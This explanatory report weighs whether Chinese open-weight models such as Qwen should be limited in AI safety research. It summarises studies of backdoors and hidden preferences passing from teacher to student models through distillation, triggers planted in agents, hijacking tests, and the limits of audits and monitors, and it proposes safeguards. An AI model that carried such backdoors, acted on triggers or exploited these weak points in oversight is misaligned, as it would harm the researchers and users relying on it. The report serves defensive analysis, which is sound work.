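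Ordinary-looking text can carry a hidden preference between model families more easily than numbers can. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told Google's Gemma-3 to love a particular subject while giving short answers to everyday requests. They then removed every answer that mentioned the subject or that a second model judged favourable to it. When the subject was Ronald Reagan, a Qwen3-14B student trained on the remaining answers named him in 96% of its answers to questions about its favourites, and a Llama student did so in 74%. Students trained on answers from a Gemma-3 without the instruction never named him.

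The attack still worked against 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model rewrote every answer. According to Feng and colleagues, later researchers traced the transfer to faint hints in the wording, so the cause may differ from the one behind the number lists. The effect depended on the share of poisoned examples, which suggests that mixing in data from other developers' models would weaken it.

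Backdoors with a fixed trigger transfer less readily through text. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues built teacher models that refused requests containing certain words. Students trained on the teachers' text refused about 1% of such requests, roughly the rate of an untrained student. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities refused up to 85.5%, although their training data contained no examples of the backdoor. In that case, the attacker had built the trigger from words common in the training data, a method *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) developed to make backdoors survive this kind of training.

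Training on a model's output is riskier when the prompts contain its backdoor trigger. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) put a trigger in 5% of the prompts they gave to a backdoored Qwen teacher model. Small student models trained on the teacher's replies refused 62% of requests with the trigger, compared with about 10% for students trained on the same prompts but with human-written replies to the prompts that lacked the trigger.

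The group can reduce these risks by choosing a student from a different model family than the teacher and training it on the teacher's text instead of its probabilities. It should also test the student as a new model, since clean test results for the teacher are weak evidence about the student. Sumit and colleagues recommend giving teacher and student the same test inputs and training a second student without the teacher. The second student roughly doubles the cost of training, so a small group might train one only for a model it plans to publish.

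A check that needs fewer resources may become available. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to read the transferred trait from the student model's weights. It worked for nearly every student tested, but the traits were simple, such as a favourite animal, and a backdoor might be harder to read.

### When the finding itself is wrong

A model can also damage research without stealing anything. Suppose the group measures how fine-tuning weakens Qwen's refusals, and the model behaves differently whenever the system prompt gives the year as 2026. Some chat templates insert the current date, so an experiment that ran from 2025 into 2026 would mix two behaviours, and the group might mistake the effect of the date for an effect of fine-tuning. Fixing the date and saving the exact text of every prompt takes little effort and makes such errors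 much easier to find.

Something similar has already happened, apparently by accident. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards during reinforcement learning raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a mathematics test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Meta's Llama and the American OLMo2 improved little or got worse under the same treatment, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on a newer test. Qwen's results on the first test alone had made it look as if the rewards hardly mattered.

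*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the result to contamination, meaning that Qwen had seen the test questions in training. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen completed 54.6% of them word for word, while Llama completed 3.8%. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, only correct rewards gave steady gains. Other researchers attribute the result to Qwen's tendency to reason in code or to its general strength, and the question is still open.

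Whatever the cause, repeating the experiment on other model families showed that the result did not apply to language models in general. The same check would expose a planted condition, because a developer in Hangzhou can't plant it in a model that someone else trained from scratch. The group only has to notice that an effect appears in Qwen and not in other families, and can do so without knowing the trigger or suspecting anyone.

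A mismatch between two companies' models is weak evidence of sabotage, however. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of OLMo-2, taken from different stages of its development, on identical answers with identical random rewards, and got different outcomes. If results can differ between two stages of one model, they can also differ between two companies' models for innocent reasons. Testing a model from a third family helps to show which result is unusual.

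The comparison models also have to be independent. A model with an American name may not be, since Inkling's training data included some text generated by Kimi, and a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers showed most of R1's biases. OLMo is a good choice because its developer, the non-profit Ai2, publishes the training data as well as the weights. Even independent model families could have been trained on the same leaked benchmark or poisoned web page.

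Adding a second model family roughly doubles the computing cost, and work on activations may need new code for each architecture. A small group can save money by repeating only the experiment that supports its main claim, possibly on a smaller model. If the study is about Qwen itself, for example its political bias, a second family can serve only as a comparison. In that case, the group can repeat the study with varied dates, names and wording, and describe its result as a finding about the version of Qwen it tested.

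| Use | Worst plausible outcome | Measures needed | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading activations offline | A false finding about how models work | No network; fixed dates and saved prompts; main result repeated on another family | Low: errors that the families share |
| Running benchmark questions | Misleading scores, or a leak through displayed text | The same, plus plain-text display and some hand marking; a container for coding tests | Low: leaked questions and hidden conditions that the test never meets |
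| Writing code that people will run | Stolen passwords, or a security hole or wrong calculation in published software | First run in a container without secrets; approved packages only; review of critical parts; scanner; second model | Moderate: subtle errors that look like ordinary mistakes |
| Acting as an agent with credentials | Theft or destruction of everything the credentials reach | Short-lived credentials for one project; short list of destinations; monitor from another developer; log on a separate machine; human approval for irreversible steps | Moderate to high: misuse of permitted sites, and damage before anyone reads the log |
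| Generating training data for another model | A bias or backdoor in a model that other people use | Student from another family; text instead of probabilities; data from several developers; comparison student; full tests of the student | Moderate: faint signals that no filter removes |

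## Whether the security concerns justify limiting Chinese models in safety research

Existing rules let most university groups use Qwen, but some people in Washington want tighter restrictions. Whether new limits should cover safety research depends on how much of that research uses Chinese weights, what could replace them, and how much risk a limit would remove.

### How much research runs on Chinese weights

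The best available count of language model use in research comes from *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026), which used software to search 21 million scientific articles for models that researchers had used, not just mentioned. It found 157,446 papers that used language models between January 2023 and June 2026. Of the 45,125 from the first half of 2026, 21,555 (48%) used Qwen.

Most of the 2026 papers used models from several families. Of those, 62.1% used Qwen, 64.6% used OpenAI's GPT, and 26.2% used DeepSeek. Among papers that used only one family, 22.0% used Qwen. Dunivin treats papers with several families as a rough sign of research about AI itself, and most safety and interpretability studies probably belong in that group. Nobody appears to have counted safety studies separately.

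Many of these authors work in China, which raises the totals. Among single-family papers whose first and last authors had no visible link to China, Dunivin estimates that 9.2% relied on a Chinese open model in 2026, up from 0.3% in 2023. For papers from Chinese institutions, the 2026 figure was 37.1%. The group with no visible link to China includes Japan and India as well as the West, and nearly a quarter of the single-family papers had no usable information about where their authors worked. So roughly one in eleven single-family papers from outside China would have needed a different model if Chinese weights had been off limits. Dunivin's figures don't include a matching estimate for papers that compare several families.

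The study by Dunivin, who works at the University of Stuttgart, itself depended on a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to label the passages used to train the counting software.

Some well-known safety results also came from Chinese weights. In the original experiments on emergent misalignment (bad behaviour that extends beyond the narrow training that caused it), Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B showed the strongest effect of any open model tested. The SilentCall agents were Qwen3 models, and CrowdStrike's finding about code for Tibetan and Uyghur customers came from DeepSeek-R1.

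A ban on Chinese models would have made CrowdStrike's study impossible, since only that study had to use one. The ban would have somewhat delayed SilentCall, which could probably have planted its backdoor in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, since other researchers did something similar with that model.

### Why researchers chose Qwen

Safety research needs open weights more than most fields do. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, published by CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, found that most studies involving fine-tuning or a model's internals required the weights. Researchers using closed models did little more than send prompts and read the answers.

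Qwen's advantage among open models is its range. Lambert, who worked at the non-profit Ai2, argued in mid-2025 that Qwen had displaced Meta's Llama as the standard base for open research, according to TBPN Digest's *America needs its own DeepSeek* (2025). DeepSeek's models were too large for most researchers to fine-tune, whereas the Qwen3 family alone has 66 models by Lambert and Brand's count. A student can develop a method on a model that fits on a laptop, then repeat it on a larger one with almost the same code.

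Licences mattered too. Writing about Qwen 3 in May 2025, the programmer Simon Willison quoted Lambert's view that the licences of Llama and Google's Gemma were much more restrictive than those of Chinese models, and so more likely to make an IT department refuse a model.

Researchers also choose models based on the tools available for them. Deng, Wang and colleagues released Qwen-Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, so interpretability groups don't have to train their own. The tools come from the Qwen team, so a group that suspects Alibaba of planting something in the models should not rely on them alone.

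Capability is a smaller factor, but it matters for agents. In a post collected on the aggregator Backlist, the interpretability researcher A. Karvonen reported that Qwen-3.5-27B did better than Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on a long interpretability task, though this is one person's result on a single task.

### What could take its place

For work on a single graphics card, the obvious American replacements for Chinese models are gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma, and the French company Mistral also publishes small models. Switching would often be easy. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), an interpretability study of how models count letters, used twelve models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, all on one 48-gigabyte card. Without Qwen, it would still have had eight models from two families.

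Ai2's OLMo is better than Qwen for some purposes because its training data is public, so researchers can trace a behaviour back to its source in that data. EleutherAI's Pythia models are an alternative built for studying how behaviour changes with model size, but they are old and much less capable than Qwen3.

The largest models are harder to replace. *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, a post by the Stanford scholar Graham Webster in the newsletter Transpacifica, overstates the case in claiming that Chinese laboratories provide practically all the up-to-date open language models. Lambert and Brand found that gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super each had 17 to 20 times the downloads typical for models of their size and age, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 had fewer than was typical. But the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee, which want less use of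 Chinese models, also concluded that the United States lacks a competitive open alternative at the price and performance customers want. That gap would matter to a group studying how very capable agents misbehave.

4o4 AI's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* summarises Lambert's forecast that American open models will begin to regain ground in early 2027. If he is right, limiting Chinese models then would hinder researchers less than limiting them now.

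### Who wants limits, and why

The broadest proposals would keep Chinese models out of the United States altogether. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would forbid importing AI technology developed in China. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* reports that in the summer of 2026, officials discussed applying export controls to what American companies obtain from abroad, and declaring a national emergency to restrict commercial transactions involving Chinese models. That discussion followed the allegation, which Moonshot denies, that the company had trained Kimi K3 on the output of American models.

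The chairmen of the two House committees ask for less, limiting their recommendations to government systems, federal contracts and critical infrastructure. The chairmen extend the comparison with Huawei to DJI's drones, another cheap product that Americans came to depend on. They also cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" to make other countries dependent.

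Remler, at CNAS, argues that a Chinese model's dangers "travel with the technology" even when it runs far from Beijing, because any system built on the model inherits its ideology and exploitable weaknesses. If so, running the weights on a university server stops data going to China but doesn't remove these risks.

Yet none of his six recommendations would ban private use. He wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each Chinese release, the cyber security agency CISA to issue alerts, and the Energy Department to run classified adversarial tests. He also proposes testing standards for cloud companies, monthly meetings with allies and twice-yearly reports on China's AI industry. He complains that Western experts have concentrated on American models and left an "analytical vacuum" about Chinese ones.

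Fedasiuk, of the American Enterprise Institute, calls a ban unenforceable. Dozens of sites carry copies of DeepSeek and Qwen, and a ban broad enough to work would also cover thousands of derivative models whose makers have no connection to China's security services. He would instead require models on American cloud platforms to reach minimum scores on safety tests, which he expects would exclude many Chinese models. He would also require companies to disclose where they process users' data, and bar federal contractors from using models that process data on servers accessible to a foreign adversary.

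Opponents of limits give different reasons. An Atlantic Council article recommends regulating "conduct, not code" and notes that American scientists use these models. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls the House committees' account of the security risks "a bit handwavy" and would prefer that the government support American open models. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, fears that policy aimed at the current dispute will make open models of every origin permanently second class. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to open weights may undermine the safety it is meant to protect.

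Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that people on every side keep the debate shallow to suit their own goals. Many do have something to gain. American laboratories compete with the Chinese developers, Lambert promotes publicly funded American open models, and researchers like free models. Few of them distinguish between using Chinese models in safety research and using them in a company's customer-service software.

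### When no audit can clear a model

The strongest reason for caution is that no test can show that a model has no hidden triggers. Fedasiuk, who opposes a ban, accepts that no certificate could guarantee that, even for a medium-sized model. Uren replies that hard-to-detect risks exist in any AI system and that organisations should plan for them wherever a model comes from.

Uren is right that testing can't show that either gpt-oss-20b or Qwen3.8-27B is safe. But when test results can't change people's opinions much, their prior opinions matter more, and it is reasonable to think a Chinese developer is more likely than a Western one to obey a secret order from Beijing. The question is how much that difference should count in deciding whether to limit Chinese models in safety research.

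Suppose a Chinese model has a 1% chance of containing a planted backdoor and an American one 0.1%. Switching to the American model lowers the chance by 0.9 percentage points. For a group that reads activations on an offline machine, the worst likely result of a backdoor is a false finding, which repeating the main experiment on another model family would probably expose. The same reduction matters much more for an agent that holds passwords to a shared cluster, because a backdoor could lead to the theft of everything the agent can reach. This is a much stronger reason to limit what a model may do than to limit which models a group may study.

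Even for agents, a model's country of origin is a poor guide to the weaknesses that testers have measured. R1 did worse than the American models in CAISI's hijacking test, by a margin far larger than any plausible estimate of the risk from planted backdoors. But GLM-5.2, also Chinese, withstood every publicly known attack. A laboratory that chose its agents by tested resistance to hijacking would reject R1 and might accept GLM-5.2.

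The audit argument also counts against most American models. Willison, drawing on Lambert, traces the problem to secret training data, and Meta and Google do not publish theirs either. A funder worried mainly about data that nobody can inspect would have to ask researchers to use a model with published training data, such as OLMo, and the researchers would lose a good deal of capability.

### Dependence on the next release

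The House chairmen and Remler also fear that wide use of Chinese models gives Beijing leverage. The usual reply is that nobody can recall weights people have already downloaded, and Webster agrees that withdrawing a released model would have no practical effect. Sequoia Capital points out, though, that if China stopped releasing its best models, existing products would keep working but fall behind, because their makers count on each new release as a stronger base.

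Beijing's leverage is over future models, and it matters less in research than in business. Even if Alibaba never publishes another model, a paper about Qwen3.8-27B remains correct, and anyone with a stored copy can repeat the experiments. A group studying how fine-tuning changes refusals can use one model for years, whereas a company selling a coding assistant has to match its competitors every few months. The most exposed research groups are those that study the newest and most capable agents.

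A Western ban is an odd response to this danger because it would immediately impose the loss that Beijing might impose later. The leverage argument supports paying for good alternatives and asking researchers to keep their methods portable between model families. The first group of recommendations in the House committees' report is about funding such alternatives.

Webster also thinks China's restrictions could involve developers training a model to be more limited before they publish it. Foreign researchers would then receive weights that government-supervised developers had deliberately weakened, possibly without saying how. Research groups would have to test each release as a new model, even if they trusted the last one.

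### Studying the models people distrust

A restriction on research would stop people from examining the models that worry governments. Remler complains of an analytical vacuum, and outsiders such as CrowdStrike and Cohere have done much of the work that partly fills it, which strengthens the argument against a restriction.

Supporters of limits can answer that government laboratories could do this work under controlled conditions, as Remler proposes for the Energy Department. Classified testing would let investigators use secret intelligence about likely triggers, which university researchers don't have. But the results might never reach the companies and universities that run the models, and a public claim that outsiders can test is harder to dismiss as political. The two kinds of testing complement each other, and existing American rules leave some room for both by allowing waivers or exceptions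 for research.

The argument supports only studies of Chinese models themselves, a limit that people who make it often overlook. A group that fine-tunes Qwen to learn about language models in general could use Gemma instead. If Congress adopted a strict rule with a generous exception for security research, most of the safety papers in Dunivin's count would probably not qualify for the exception.

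### Results that may not carry over

Suppose a government approved only American models for its own use. Safety findings from Qwen might then describe models the government never runs. Supporters of limits could conclude that researchers should work on the approved models from the start. Opponents could reply that researchers can't tell whether a finding generalizes without testing it on several model families, including Chinese ones.

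Evidence is mixed on whether findings from one model family hold in others. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reports shared geometry in a study of 23 models from six families, including Qwen2.5, Llama, Gemma and Pythia. Findings about how networks represent concepts may therefore carry over quite well. Other results, such as Qwen's gains in mathematics from random rewards, did not carry over.

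Both sides of the debate have reason to worry about the 3,544 papers from the first half of 2026 that used Qwen as their only model family. If a finding from one of these papers holds only for Qwen, it doesn't help people who use approved models. Requiring papers to report their main result on a second model family, of any origin, would solve most of this problem.

### Code that travels

Remler worries about start-up code that reaches a defence contractor, and safety research carries a similar risk. Researchers publish testing tools, which AI companies and government institutes install on machines that hold unreleased models. Suppose a student uses Qwen to write an add-on for Inspect, the UK institute's testing toolkit. The project is harmless, but the add-on could end up running on a machine that holds valuable secrets.

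Most of the flaws that testers have reported would not spread that way, because they appeared when the prompt named a particular kind of customer. The student's prompt would not name one, or indicate to the model where the add-on will end up. A deliberate backdoor could use a trigger that appears in the project, such as the toolkit's name, but nobody has reported one.

Ordinary mistakes in model-written code would spread to the institutes that install it, whether the model was Chinese or American. Mistakes from either kind of model are best caught by the institute receiving the code, because the code doesn't show which model wrote it. An institute that installs outside tools has to review them whatever the university's policy says. The university could help by recording which model wrote which parts, which takes one line in each code update. If someone later found a trigger in Qwen, people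 would then know what to recheck.

### What each option would do

| Option | Risk removed | Research lost | Ease of evasion through derivative models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban on Chinese weights | Planted backdoors and dependence on Beijing, among people who obey; tampered copies of American models remain | All independent study of Chinese models; perhaps one in eleven single-model studies outside China must switch | Very easy: renamed copies and mirrors abroad |
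| Ban by use (government systems, agents with sensitive credentials) | Much of the possible damage | Little, if studying the models stays legal | Fairly easy, unless suppliers know and disclose the base model |
| Disclosure | None directly; helps people trace products after a discovery | Almost none | Fairly easy: a vendor may not know its own base |
| Testing before use | Known weaknesses such as hijacking; few hidden triggers | Weeks of delay; small models may never get a test | Easy, unless every derivative needs a new test |
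| No special rule | Whatever ordinary security catches | None | Nothing to evade |

A full ban would restrict careful people most. A university with a compliance office would delete Qwen, while a careless start-up could download a fine-tuned copy under a new name from a foreign site. Inspectors can sometimes identify the base model, as people did with Rakuten's model, but someone would first have to suspect that the copy was Chinese. The ban would also apply to offline interpretability work, where the risk is lowest.

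Banning particular uses matches the risk more closely than a blanket ban. The US government already does something like this through its purchasing (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). For a safety group, the sensible equivalent would be a rule on model access to credentials and connected systems, which it could apply to every model. The weakness of such a rule is that a project can drift from reading activations to running an agent within a month, and nobody may remember to ask for permission again.

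Disclosure would change little in published research, because papers name the models they study, which is how Dunivin could count them. The Trump administration is considering making companies post their use of Chinese models on their websites, to discourage that use without banning it, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. It would be useful for researchers to also disclose the models that wrote their code and training data, because papers mention those models less consistently.

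Whether testing before use is a good compromise depends on the test. Remler's 72-hour deadline looks achievable, since the British and American assessment of Kimi K3 came out before the weights did. But a quick check of hacking ability, like that one, would not detect a hidden trigger. Neither would Fedasiuk's minimum scores, which would measure resistance to jailbreaks. Those scores could also exclude the wrong models. Safety researchers often remove a model's refusals to study them, and an American model modified this way would fail too.

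Without a special rule, a research group would rely on precautions like those DoorDash described to the House committees. The company checks files against their hashes, accepts only secure file formats and treats all model output as untrusted. Uren finds this reassuring. These precautions are good practice for any model, but a large company has security staff to enforce them, and a research group of five people usually doesn't.

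For safety research, restricting how models are used looks better than restricting them by country of origin. Restrictions on use can cover the settings where a backdoor could do serious damage while still letting researchers study Chinese models. Asking important studies to include a second model family would add protection against false findings. A general ban would prevent a good deal of research in order to remove a risk that nobody has yet demonstrated.

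### What each side would need to show

Supporters of a full ban would need to show that Chinese developers plant backdoors, or are likely to, and that the backdoors work in a laboratory that isolates its models. They would also need American replacements good enough for the research they want to keep. The House report's classified annex may contain evidence on the first point, but people without access to the annex cannot assess it.

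Limiting Chinese models according to use depends on keeping sensitive projects separate from the rest, and would fail if code and training data regularly moved from open projects into protected systems without review. Remler's case for testing depends on tests that find more than known weaknesses, but the published methods still do poorly against a developer who has read them.

Opponents of any limit have to show that a planted backdoor is unlikely and that research groups take precautions that would contain one. The first claim has some support, since no backdoor has been confirmed in years of wide use. There is hardly any evidence about the second, and nobody appears to have surveyed how many safety groups run their agents without network access, keep passwords away from them or read the logs. If most groups skip these precautions, the case for a rule is much stronger, including for groups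 running American models.
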